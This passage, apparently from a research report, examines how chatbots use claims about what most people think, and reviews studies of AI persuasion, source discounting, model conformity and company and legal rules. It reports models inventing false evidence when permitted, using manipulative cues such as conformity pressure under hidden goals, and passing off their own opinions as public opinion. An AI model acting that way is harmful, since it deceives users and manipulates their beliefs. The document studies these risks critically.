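| Persuaded, without a friendly chat | −0.16 | No |
| Unconvinced, after a friendly chat | −0.36 | Yes |

The experiment therefore offers better evidence that a doubtful companion weakens persuasion than that an agreeable one strengthens it. In Asch's terms, the unconvinced Yuu was an ally against the persuader. Among people who saw Yuu accept the advice, those who had a friendly chat with it first changed by 0.43 points more than those who did not, a significant difference. People may be more influenced by a companion they like, or the longer conversation about healthy habits may have made them more willing to improve their diets.

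Sasaki and Inaba also found that participants' acceptance of the advice rose sharply in the turn when Yuu gave in. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation, when they reread it and scored each message. They had also practised judging whether an agent had accepted persuasion. The practice and the rereading both drew attention to Yuu giving in, so participants may partly have reconstructed their own reactions to match. The attitude results are less open to this problem, but they measure what people said they wanted to eat, not what they ate.

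If a second machine that acts persuaded adds little to the influence of the first, a company that sells through chatbots would gain little from inventing an enthusiastic fellow customer. It would have more reason to keep sceptical customers out of the chat. A genuine product page with mixed reviews includes sceptics whether or not the seller wants them there.

### Changed minds and changed statements

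Chatbots can also form the majority in workplace group chats. Dolan (2026), in *People shift their political opinions to match the room*, reports on research with AI-simulated group chats in which people often adjusted their stated political opinions to the dominant view. Actu Alt Plus' *Chat de groupe* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, gives the number of participants as 360 Americans and the setting as a chat with AI colleagues.

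Both describe a change in what people said. Someone who supports a sugar tax might sound lukewarm about it in front of five colleagues who hate the idea, then vote for it the next day. Colleagues can make working life unpleasant, so a simulated workplace should produce more public compliance than a chat with five anonymous assistants. A result from the simulated workplace would overstate how much a group of chatbots changes private opinions when the user has no reason to please them.

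Lee and Lee tried to separate compliance from real changes of belief by asking participants, after each discussion, whether social pressure had made them give answers that differed from their true beliefs, and whether their actual beliefs had changed. Participants reported much more belief change (an average rating of 4.6) than compliance (2.2). Neither rating differed significantly between those who faced three opponents and those who faced one. Participants also reported less compliance on questions of value than on factual statements.

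At face value, this suggests that the agents' small influence on values was mostly private acceptance. But people who give in to pressure may not notice it, as some of Asch's subjects didn't, or may prefer to say that an argument convinced them. People who were more accepting of AI also reported more compliance and more belief change, so the ratings may partly reflect how willing people are to admit that a machine influenced them.

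Song and colleagues' participants knew the agents were software, and they gave their final opinions in a survey after the conversations, when the agents could no longer approve or disapprove. That makes pure compliance less likely than in Asch's classroom, though the participants still knew that researchers would read their answers. However, the same 90 or so people felt more pressure without perceiving more informational influence, which is the pattern compliance would produce.

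In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, average confidence on the dating task rose from 3.9 to 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 6 after unanimous advice from three AIs, and fell from 3.6 to 3.4 after divided advice. People who only wanted to go along with the AIs would have had no reason to feel surer of their answers. However, the averages include the many cases in which the AIs agreed with the participant from the start, so they don't show how confidence changed among those who switched answers.

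Measuring users later and in private would be more convincing, but Song and colleagues, Lee and Lee, Tsuchiya and Baba, and Sasaki and Inaba all finished measuring within a single session. Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 40% of the effect of talking with one chatbot lasted for a month. When several agents make the arguments, a change that came from those arguments might last about as long, but one that came from feeling outnumbered could disappear as soon as the user closes the chat.

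## Whether people discount what a machine tells them

Source discounting means giving a statement less weight because of who or what made it, as when a diner ignores a waiter's praise of the most expensive wine. If users discount what machines tell them, a chatbot's claim that most people support a tax should affect their opinions less than the same claim in a newspaper's report of a poll.

A chatbot that defends a sugar tax might argue that a similar tax elsewhere cut sales of sugary drinks, give its own opinion, or report that most people support the tax. Only the last of these is social proof, but a user could discount any one of them and accept the others.

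Users have to trust a chatbot for different things when it gives an argument, an opinion without reasons, or a report of what most people think. They can judge for themselves whether an argument makes sense, although its facts still have to be right. An opinion without reasons is worth only as much as the judgement behind it. A report of a majority view requires no judgement, but the chatbot must have access to a poll and describe it accurately. For example, a chatbot's own praise of a novel is poor evidence because it can't have enjoyed the book, but its report that readers enjoyed it could be very good evidence.

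### Comparing writers and comparing labels

Many experiments compare messages written by language models with messages written by people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 such comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found no clear difference in persuasiveness. The models were ahead by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The results varied much more than chance would explain. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the search for studies ended in May 2025.

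Newer models have outperformed human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Coaching elite debaters didn't close the gap, and only limiting the AI's output to human levels did. This suggests that much of the AI's advantage comes from how much material it can produce.

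Comparing how a person and a bot change people's opinions can't show whether people discount what a machine tells them, because the text changes along with the source. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) has this problem. In the study, 200 Hebrew speakers answered five yes-or-no policy questions, including one about a tax on fatty foods. They then discussed the questions on the messaging app Telegram or read paragraphs about them, and answered again. Everyone knew in advance whether their partner was a person or a bot.

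| Format | Answers changed, human partner | Answers changed, bot partner |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 23.6% | 19.2% |
| Written paragraph | 21.2% | 18.4% |

People changed slightly fewer answers with a bot than with a human, but neither difference was significant. With 250 answers in each group, the margin of error for a difference is at least 7 points. Even an exact tie could mean either that the bot's arguments were as good as the humans' and people didn't discount them, or that they were better but lost some of their effect because people knew a machine had made them.

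To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to show everyone the same text and change only its stated author. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind, run with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each person read a message from GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message was labelled as coming from an expert AI model, labelled as coming from a human policy expert, or left unlabelled.

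Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose 1.04 points less when the message was labeled as AI-written than when it was labeled as human-written, with an interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. This suggests that readers discounted the AI-labeled message by about a tenth, though the data are also consistent with no discount or one as large as 30%. Support rose by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label (a difference of 0.11 points), but 31% of the people who saw no label guessed that an AI had written the message.

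Most participants believed the labels, and among those who did, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants responded less to the AI label, by 3.1 points. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the label mattered so little because the messages were logical and factual, and they expect an AI label to weaken a message more when the model writes in a more personal, human style.

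### Conversations with a supposed human

Researchers have also told some people that they were chatting with a human when a model wrote all the replies. This controls the text less tightly than a fixed message does, because people may write differently if they think they are talking to a machine, and that can change the model's replies.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or other unfounded belief they held. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI and others to "an expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Neither the partner's stated identity nor a more human-like style made a significant difference.

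The deception only partly worked. In their comments afterwards, 45% of the expert group clearly described a human, while 21% suspected an AI. People in the expert group were also somewhat more likely to drop out. But the result was the same when Boissin and colleagues excluded those who suspected an AI, and when they assumed that the dropouts hadn't changed their minds. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes a similar experiment that introduced the same chatbot as a human expert, ChatGPT or a layperson. The conversations were persuasive, and this didn't appear to depend on AI being especially credible.

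Another experiment supports the view that the persuasion came mostly from the content. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments reduced its effect on conspiracy beliefs by about 7 points. Roughly halving the length of its replies made no detectable difference.

COVID-19 conspiracy theories were an exception. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used the same prompt for every conversation but told some participants that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI discounted its arguments by nearly half. Their confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points, compared with about 13 among those who were told their partner was human.

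The human label's 5.9-point advantage may overstate the discount. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180 in the human-label group. Including them would shrink the advantage to about 4 points if they had changed their minds as much as the AI group did, and to less than 2 if they hadn't changed their minds at all. People who find a conversation unconvincing may also be quicker to suspect a machine, so excluding them could make the human label look more persuasive than it was.

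Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and a statistical analysis linked this to the smaller change in belief. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, and people who have just changed their minds may be more inclined to call their conversation partner fair. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people rely more on the source when the subject affects their own health, and that they may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiments.

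### Arguing less with a machine

People sometimes resist machines less than they resist humans. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They thought they were talking to either a chatbot or another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against their initial position. People argued less and changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to a chatbot.

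The explanation is that people who argue back come up with more reasons to hold their own view. Someone who answers "yes, but it's easier to get motivated in the morning" has found another reason to prefer mornings. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was hard-coded. They saw little point in arguing with it, so they gave themselves fewer reasons to keep their original view.

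The experiments tested this explanation. People argued more with the AI, and its advantage shrank, when they learned that it could be persuaded or when their task was to persuade their partner. The AI also lost its advantage when it sent a single message that people couldn't reply to, which fits the small and insignificant effect of labeling the fixed messages about policies.

Tomaino reports the direction of these effects but not their size, and the other conversation experiments don't show the same pattern. In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, participants who were told they were talking to an AI used a narrower vocabulary but did not differ significantly in their use of words that connect arguments. In the COVID-19 experiment, people didn't clearly argue back more under either label, and if anything they argued slightly more with the AI.

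| Same model or text, different stated source | Supposed human | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed message about a policy | Policy expert | 1.0 point less persuasive, not significant |
| Conversation about unfounded beliefs | "Expert" | No significant difference |
| Conversation about COVID-19 conspiracies | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | 5.9 points less persuasive |
| Conversation about a matter of opinion | Another participant | More persuasive |

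The choice of human explains some of this, since an AI may compare well with a random stranger and less well with an expert. But it doesn't explain why a communication student would do better than an AI on COVID-19. The subject probably matters too. People have little at stake in a preference for morning exercise, but those who believe that the authorities lied about a pandemic may be suspicious of a technology company's chatbot.

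A short remark about public opinion is more like the one-way message than the long conversation. A user who asks for a summary of the sugar tax and reads that most people support it probably wouldn't have argued with a human who wrote the same sentence. So people's reluctance to argue with machines should do little to make the sentence more persuasive when a chatbot writes it.

### Ratings of machines and the machine's own opinion

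Research on trust in machines often reports more negative results than these experiments, partly because it measures something else. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI, especially in comparison with a human expert. In another experiment, people rated an adviser as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but they did not rate its advice lower and were just as willing to use it.

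Research on health messages shows the same split. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that people rated GPT-3's pro-vaccination messages above those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) when they didn't know the sources, but preferred the CDC's when they did. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, an AI label made no significant difference to people's trust in a text or their intention to act on it, compared with no stated source.

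People can therefore say that they prefer human sources and still change their minds about as much for a machine as for a person. Surveying users about whether they trust chatbots' claims about public opinion would be a poor way to find out whether those claims influence them.

Psychologists call the tendency to prefer human judgement "algorithm aversion" and the opposite tendency "algorithm appreciation". Which one people show depends largely on the task. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* reviews evidence that people prefer a human when a question is subjective or moral, because they think machines lack minds and emotions. People consider AI recommenders more competent than humans when a product's usefulness matters more than the pleasure it gives. They also think AI is less competent at advising on society's problems.

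This evidence suggests that people would discount a chatbot's opinion of a novel more than its opinion of a vacuum cleaner, and its opinion that a tax is fair more than its prediction about soft drink sales. In all the experiments with labels, the model gave reasons along with its opinion, so none of them tested an opinion alone. Tomaino and Jung's pilot studies suggest that "I think the tax is a good idea" would have little influence by itself, because many people doubt that a chatbot really holds an opinion.

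A chatbot could partly avoid this problem by describing what people think. Believing that machines can't appreciate fiction is no reason to reject a chatbot's statement that 50,000 readers gave a novel five stars. Similarly, a user who thinks fairness is a matter for humans might ignore a chatbot's view of the tax but be interested in its summary of a poll.

People's distrust of machines also depends on how conversational the machines are. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which 477 people asked a chatbot a health question and received a false answer. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the answers more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar think a conversational style weakens the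 "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines lack human intuition and can't make subjective judgements.

The health chatbot experiment measured how credible people found the information, so it doesn't show that a friendly chatbot changes more minds. A human-like style affected people's beliefs no more than a neutral one in Boissin and colleagues' experiment. But their model gave long factual arguments about beliefs people already held, while the health chatbot answered a single question. A claim about majority opinion is more like the health answer, because users often have little to judge it by except how it sounds.

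### Reports of what other people think

None of these experiments attributed the same consensus claim to a person, a poll and a chatbot, and none randomised whether a chatbot's answer about a policy included such a claim. Halimeh and colleagues' experiment with coffee and hotels was the closest test with products. It randomised the claim but not its source, so it couldn't show whether people gave the claim less weight because it came from a machine.

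Gallegos and colleagues' policy messages provide a little indirect evidence. The researchers had GPT-4o include expert endorsements as well as evidence, so each message reported other people's views to some extent. If readers had strongly distrusted an AI's account of what experts think, the AI label should have weakened the messages more than it did. But the endorsements were only one part of each message, and an endorsement from a few experts isn't a claim about what most people believe.

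People might discount a chatbot's claims about what the majority thinks either more or less than they discount its arguments. "Most people support the tax" is a factual claim, and people seem to accept factual claims from an AI about as readily as from a human. But a user may wonder how the chatbot could know what most people think, or suspect that it is just trying to please them. An argument would keep some of its force despite these doubts because the user can still think it through, whereas a majority claim rests only on the chatbot's word.

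### How much a second-hand majority is worth

To work out how much a user should discount a chatbot's report, take a factual claim that the user thinks is as likely to be true as false, such as that sugar taxes reduce sugar consumption. Suppose that a majority of people accepts 75% of true claims of this kind and 25% of false ones. A user who sees a reliable poll showing majority support should then become 75% confident that the claim is true.

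Now suppose the user hears about the majority from a chatbot. In 60% of cases the chatbot reports public opinion faithfully, and in the other 40% it says "most people agree" whatever people think. If the claim is true, the chance of hearing "most people agree" is

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 = 0.85

and if the claim is false, the chance is

0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.55

The user's confidence after hearing it should therefore be

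0.85 / (0.85 + 0.55) ≈ 0.61

The chatbot's report should raise the user's confidence in the claim by only 11 points, compared with 25 for a reliable poll. The chatbot says "most people agree" 70% of the time, and a majority really exists in five out of seven of those cases, so the user should be about 71% confident that one exists (0.5/0.7). Confidence in the claim should rise less, because even a real majority is imperfect evidence for it.

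By the same calculation, if the chatbot is faithful with probability *r*, its report should move a user who starts at 50% by *r*/(2 − *r*) of the distance that a reliable poll would.

| How often the chatbot reports faithfully | Confidence after "most people agree" | Share of a reliable poll's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 90% | 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 67% | 67% |
| 60% | 61% | 43% |
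| 30% | 54% | 18% |
| 0% | 50% | 0% |

People should discount a chatbot's report by more than they might expect from its error rate. A poll loses a third of its effect when reported by a chatbot that is faithful 80% of the time, because all of the chatbot's errors are in the same direction. If a chatbot that is faithful 60% of the time guessed at random the rest of the time, it would raise the user's confidence to 65% instead of 61%.

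When the same chatbot says "most people disagree", however, the user should believe it completely, because it never says this by mistake. The user should then drop from 50% to 25%, as if they had seen the poll. People make similar allowances when, for example, a car dealer advises them against buying a car.

The same reasoning applies to political bias. A user who thinks a chatbot favours the left should discount its claim that most people support a sugar tax, but not a claim that most people oppose one. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had read a strong warning about a model's bias rated it 0.31 SD less persuasive in their conversation. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell less, by 0.10 SD.

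These calculations assume that the user knows how reliable the chatbot is, which few people do. A user could estimate this by asking about many different claims and counting how often the chatbot answers "most people agree". If half of the claims have majority support, the chance of getting that answer ten times in a row is about 0.1% for a faithful chatbot, about 3% for the 60% chatbot, and 100% for a chatbot that always gives it. Someone who asks only about the sugar tax learns almost nothing about the chatbot's reliability.

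People may not be good at spotting false claims from a machine either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models talked people into an answer to a factual question in 81% of conversations when the answer was true and 71% when it was false. Human persuaders succeeded in 59% and 34%. People resisted false answers much less when a model argued for them, but the models and humans used different words, so the models may have argued better.

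Checking the source would help more than guessing how reliable the chatbot is. A user who reads the poll a chatbot links to no longer has to rely on the chatbot's summary. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, nearly half of the participants used a verification tool when offered one. Trust in the chatbot fell only among those who clicked, and a small warning icon wasn't enough to lower it. Some of those who clicked may have been more sceptical from the start, which would exaggerate the tool's effect.

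The report would have little effect on users' opinions of a tax, whether or not they discounted it. At the rate found in the American poll experiment, a report that surprised users by 20 points would raise their support by 2.7 points if they trusted it as much as a poll. If they discounted it as the 60% example recommends, and the effect on their opinions shrank in proportion, their support would rise by about 1.2 points, or 0.03 SD. A survey would need tens of thousands of participants to reliably detect an effect that small.

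## When a chatbot says that most people agree

The experiments suggest that if a chatbot tells a user that most people support a sugar tax, the user's own opinion will move only slightly. But a chatbot can make the same remark to millions of people, including people who never asked what others think. The size of the problem depends on how often models make such claims and how often the claims are wrong.

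### How often models mention other people

Poungpeth and colleagues audited chatbots for persuasion that users hadn't requested. They took 40 questions from Reddit forums on politics, marketing, mental health and general knowledge, and had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, discuss them over several turns with users simulated by models. Another model then labelled up to three persuasive techniques in each of 7,657 replies, and found at least one technique in all but three replies.

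Most of this was ordinary reasoning. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of replies and framing in 34.3%. Social proof was not among the six most common techniques, so it appeared in no more than 19.6% of replies, the share for encouragement, which was among the six. Each reply could have only three labels, so some passing remarks may have been missed, and only about 58% of the labels matched those of human experts in a test.

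The techniques varied with the topic. Logical appeals appeared in 75.9% of replies about politics, while the most distinctive technique in conversations about mental health was encouragement, which appeared in 53.1% of replies. In the audit's examples of social proof, a chatbot comforts the user without claiming that most people hold some view. In one, it tells a student with depression that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode, and in another it tells a smoker that millions of people have been in the same position and many have quit.

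A sentence like "most people support this tax" is closer to an injunctive norm, since it is about what people approve of. The audit lists injunctive norms among the techniques that Reddit users used but that were rare or absent in the models' replies. Models therefore seem to make such claims only rarely when they aren't told to persuade.

Chatbots mention other people much more when told to persuade. For *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to change a person's mind about subjects such as abortion and the death penalty, using either emotional or rational arguments. Four researchers checked 517 of the replies for Cialdini's six principles of persuasion. They found social proof in 59%, more than any other principle. Authority was next at 46%, then commitment and consistency at 42%, and reciprocity appeared in only 2%. Social proof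 was more common in emotional arguments than in rational ones. The newest model tested was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models may behave differently.

The more recent *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower definition. It counted pressure to conform, but not a mere mention of what others think, among eight manipulative cues in conversations between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and members of the public. When the model had a hidden goal on a policy question but no instruction to manipulate, 8.8% of its replies contained at least one of the eight cues. When the researchers told it to use them, the share rose to 30.3%. Appeals to fear, attacks on outsiders and appeals to guilt were the most common, so pressure to conform made up at most a quarter of the cues.

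A company or campaign that writes a chatbot's instructions can therefore make the chatbot use social proof much more, and the user normally can't see those instructions.

### How well models know public opinion

A researcher can get a model's estimate of public opinion by asking for the percentages directly, or by having the model play many imaginary respondents and counting their answers. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two methods on 84 questions about US policy. The study tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, against a survey of about 60,000 Americans. For each question, it looked at 20 groups, such as white women who call themselves moderate. The direct estimate of the average opinion was closer to the survey in 73% of cases, and its error was about 10 points smaller on a 100-point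 scale.

Imaginary respondents represent a group poorly because they are too much alike. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy. A model playing a member of that group will tend to give the most likely answer, which is support. If it does this twenty times, counting the answers can make a modest majority look overwhelming or even unanimous.

The same thing happened in a test using surveys from the United States and Germany. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, had several models play up to 500 respondents each. In the German panels from two of the three models, no simulated respondent named immigration as an important issue, although 23% of real Germans did. The panels' percentages were wrong by 12.39 points on average. When Doudkin instead asked the models what share of the population would choose each answer,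 the average error was 6.27 points.

Newer models still simulate survey respondents inaccurately. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared six models with real survey results on eight issues and found average gaps of 23 to 31 points. GPT-6 Sol was off by 31 points and the much older GPT-4.1 mini by 30. Simulated people can also agree too often when they talk to each other. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave groups of model agents the same starting answers to a logic puzzle as real groups of people. The agents reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people.

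Whether an average error of 6 points is small enough to trust a claim about "most people" depends on how evenly opinion is split. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an average error of 6.27 points implies a standard deviation of about 7.9 points. Suppose that 45% of people really support the sugar tax. The model's estimate will wrongly show a majority whenever it is more than 5 points too high. Five points is 0.64 standard deviations, so this will happen 26% of the time.

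| Real support for the tax | Chance of a false majority, average error 6.27 points | Chance of a false majority, average error 12.39 points |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 26% | 37% |
| 40% | 10% | 26% |
| 30% | under 1% | 10% |

A model that estimates percentages directly should therefore rarely mistake a clearly unpopular policy for a popular one, but on a closely divided question its estimate is a poor guide to which side has the majority. The risk of error may be higher than the table suggests, because most of Doudkin's questions were about behaviour and life events, such as getting married or visiting an emergency room, and many of the answers were rare. When the true share is 3%, an estimate can be at most 3 percentage points too low, but when it is 45%, the estimate can be far off in either direction.

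Errors can also lean one way. During the 2024 US presidential election, researchers regularly asked a range of models to predict how voters would rate the candidates. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared nine of these models with five polls. All nine overestimated the share of people who viewed Kamala Harris favourably. The median prediction was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o's was above 80%. The polls showed opinion of Harris almost evenly divided, so a chatbot that relied on the median estimate would have wrongly reported that a clear majority viewed her favourably. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller, at 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on the poll. One election isn't enough to establish a general political lean, and these models are now old.

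Web access did not consistently improve the 2024 models' estimates. Models seem to do better when they are given the right figure. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 by giving them the national result of a survey question and having them estimate how a particular group, such as people of a certain age or region, had answered. On recent opinion surveys, about 6% of the answers in their estimates would have had to move to another option to match the real result. This suggests that the models can use a poll once they have one, but it doesn't show how well they know national opinion, because they were given the national result.

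When a model reports what most people think, it may be giving its own opinion. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models whether they agreed with a series of statements and whether most people would. The two answers matched about 90% of the time. Some of this overlap is expected, since most people agree with many commonsense statements and a good model should too. But on a disputed tax, the same tendency could lead a model to misreport its own opinion as public opinion.

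A model's answer may also confuse what people think with what people believe others think. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested four models and found that they were good at estimating people's guesses about how many others would contribute money to address climate change. But such guesses can be badly wrong, as they were among the Saudi men who underestimated their neighbours' support for women's work. A model that presents the common guess as the truth would repeat the public's mistake and give it more authority.

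In all of these tests, models gave a considered estimate or a survey answer. None of the tests measured how often "most people agree" is true when a model writes it in passing.

A false majority in the conversation itself can also mislead models, because they yield to majorities much as people do. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested six small open models by asking them a question and then repeating a wrong answer six times. When the repeated answer had no stated source, the models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to check their work. The figure was 57.4% when the wrong answer was attributed to several people, 79.4% for a panel of experts, and 74.8% for an unknown web page, so repetition mattered more than the apparent crowd. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026), four somewhat larger models gave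 the same wrong answer as nine supposed experts 37% of the time on reading questions and 64% on moral ones, though they would have made some of those errors anyway. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) found something like normative influence in five of six models, which went along with others more often when told that their votes would be public and would affect how they were evaluated. If a user writes that everyone opposes the sugar tax, or a campaign's web page claims that everyone supports it, the chatbot may therefore repeat the claim as fact.

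### Telling the model to be accurate

One simple remedy is to instruct the model to say only what is true. Costello and colleagues tested this in the third of four experiments, which together had 3,996 American participants. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it.

With no instruction about accuracy, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against them. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief by just 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0. The instruction therefore more than halved the model's ability to mislead people, while reducing its ability to correct them slightly. The comparison is between separate groups of volunteers, but such a large drop in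 the ability to mislead is unlikely to be due to chance.

The instruction worked partly by reducing the share of clearly false claims in arguments for the conspiracies from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of those conversations, the model also failed to argue for the theory and often argued against it while setting out the facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points.

An accuracy instruction should help with invented majorities for the same reason. It rules out claiming that 72% of a town supports a tax when no such poll exists. But the model has to detect that the poll doesn't exist, and a model that overestimates support for a policy by 10 points could follow the instruction and still be wrong. For public opinion, an instruction to cite a poll or make no claim would probably be safer than one to be accurate.

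Accuracy also doesn't guarantee relevance. Even when GPT-4o kept to the instruction and argued for the conspiracy, it had 64% of its usual effect, because it could select suggestive facts and leave out their context. A chatbot could use a real majority in the same way. For example, if a user asks whether a sugar tax reduces obesity, the chatbot could reply that 70% of people support one. Even if that figure is accurate, it's at best indirect evidence about obesity. Costello and colleagues didn't test such claims, and an instruction that covers only truth wouldn't prevent them.

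Developers also differ in what they allow. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models explicit permission to invent evidence. When told to promote a conspiracy, GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. The share of false claims was 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. In early 2026, a campaign that wanted a chatbot to invent a majority would have had more success with some models than others.

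### Company rules and laws

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how the company wants its models to behave, has followed five values since a revision in October 2026. Two of them apply directly to claims about majorities: honesty and transparency, and human agency. The 2025 version was more specific. It prohibited models from steering users towards an agenda of their own, including through psychological manipulation or selective emphasis.

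Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to change people's beliefs through evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and to appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude may not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution also forbids creating a false impression through technically true statements. This rule covers citing a real majority in a misleading way, which an instruction to be accurate would miss. Businesses that build products on Claude can't switch off the ban on manipulating users against their own interests.

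These documents describe what the companies intend, but training doesn't always achieve it. In the conspiracy experiment, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 made many false claims, though the researchers had told it that it could invent evidence.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that this defines manipulation mainly by its outcome. They argue that developers should also test for attempts at manipulation, because such attempts can be observed before release and can harm people even when they fail. Their experiments measured outcomes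 well short of significant harm, partly because many small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society.

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials took effect in October 2024. It forbids businesses to create, buy or sell reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product, including reviews written by AI. It also bans buying or selling fake signs of social media influence, such as bot-generated followers, when the buyer wants them for a commercial purpose. The rule doesn't cover political opinion.

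### Three answers about the sugar tax

The companies' rules and the law differ fairly widely in which answers they forbid. Suppose first that a user asks how popular a proposed sugar tax is. The chatbot replies that 58% of adults supported it and 30% opposed it in a survey last May, and links to the survey. This breaks none of the rules, because the user asked for the information, can check it, and can see how many people disagree. The answer could still mislead if the chatbot had picked the most favourable of several polls, which would count as selective emphasis.

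A second user asks whether the tax is a good idea, and the chatbot says that "most people agree it's sensible" without giving a source. If the model has no good basis for the claim, the answer does not meet either company's standards of honesty, even if the claim is true. It also addresses the tax's popularity when the user asked about its merits. The answer is almost certainly legal. Moving an opinion by a point or two is far less than the significant harm that Article 5 requires, and the American rule covers only reviews and testimonials.

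In the third case, a campaign instructs its chatbot to say that 72% of people in the user's town support the tax, although nobody has asked them. Both companies' rules forbid this. The claim is also deceptive in the sense of Article 5, but a prosecutor would still have to show that it distorted people's decisions and was likely to do significant harm. That would be difficult to prove for one tax and one user. It might be easier if the campaign reached a large part of the electorate just before a vote, though the effect on each voter would still be small.

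| Answer | Company rules | EU AI Act, Article 5 | US rule on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced poll figure that the user asked for | Allowed | Allowed | Doesn't apply |
| Unsourced "most people agree" | Falls short on honesty if the model has no good basis | Almost certainly allowed | Doesn't apply |
| Invented majority | Forbidden | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Doesn't apply to politics |

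If the chatbot in the third case were selling a novel and quoted an enthusiastic reader who didn't exist, the American rule could apply. If it said only that thousands of readers loved the book, as one model did about a title with 12 reviews in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, there would be no specific fake review. The older American ban on deceptive advertising would probably cover that claim. American law therefore protects book buyers from an invented majority more clearly than it protects voters.

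### When a majority belongs in the answer

A chatbot that never mentioned what others think would leave users to rely on their own guesses about public opinion, which are often poor. In Saudi Arabia, accurate information about their neighbours' views helped men act on opinions they already held. Majorities also matter for their own sake in a democracy, so someone deciding whether to start a petition for a cycle lane has good reason to ask how many residents want one.

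Agreement can also be evidence, especially when it comes from experts on a question of fact. A chatbot that described the causes of climate change without mentioning that 97% of climate scientists agree human activity is the main one would omit relevant evidence.

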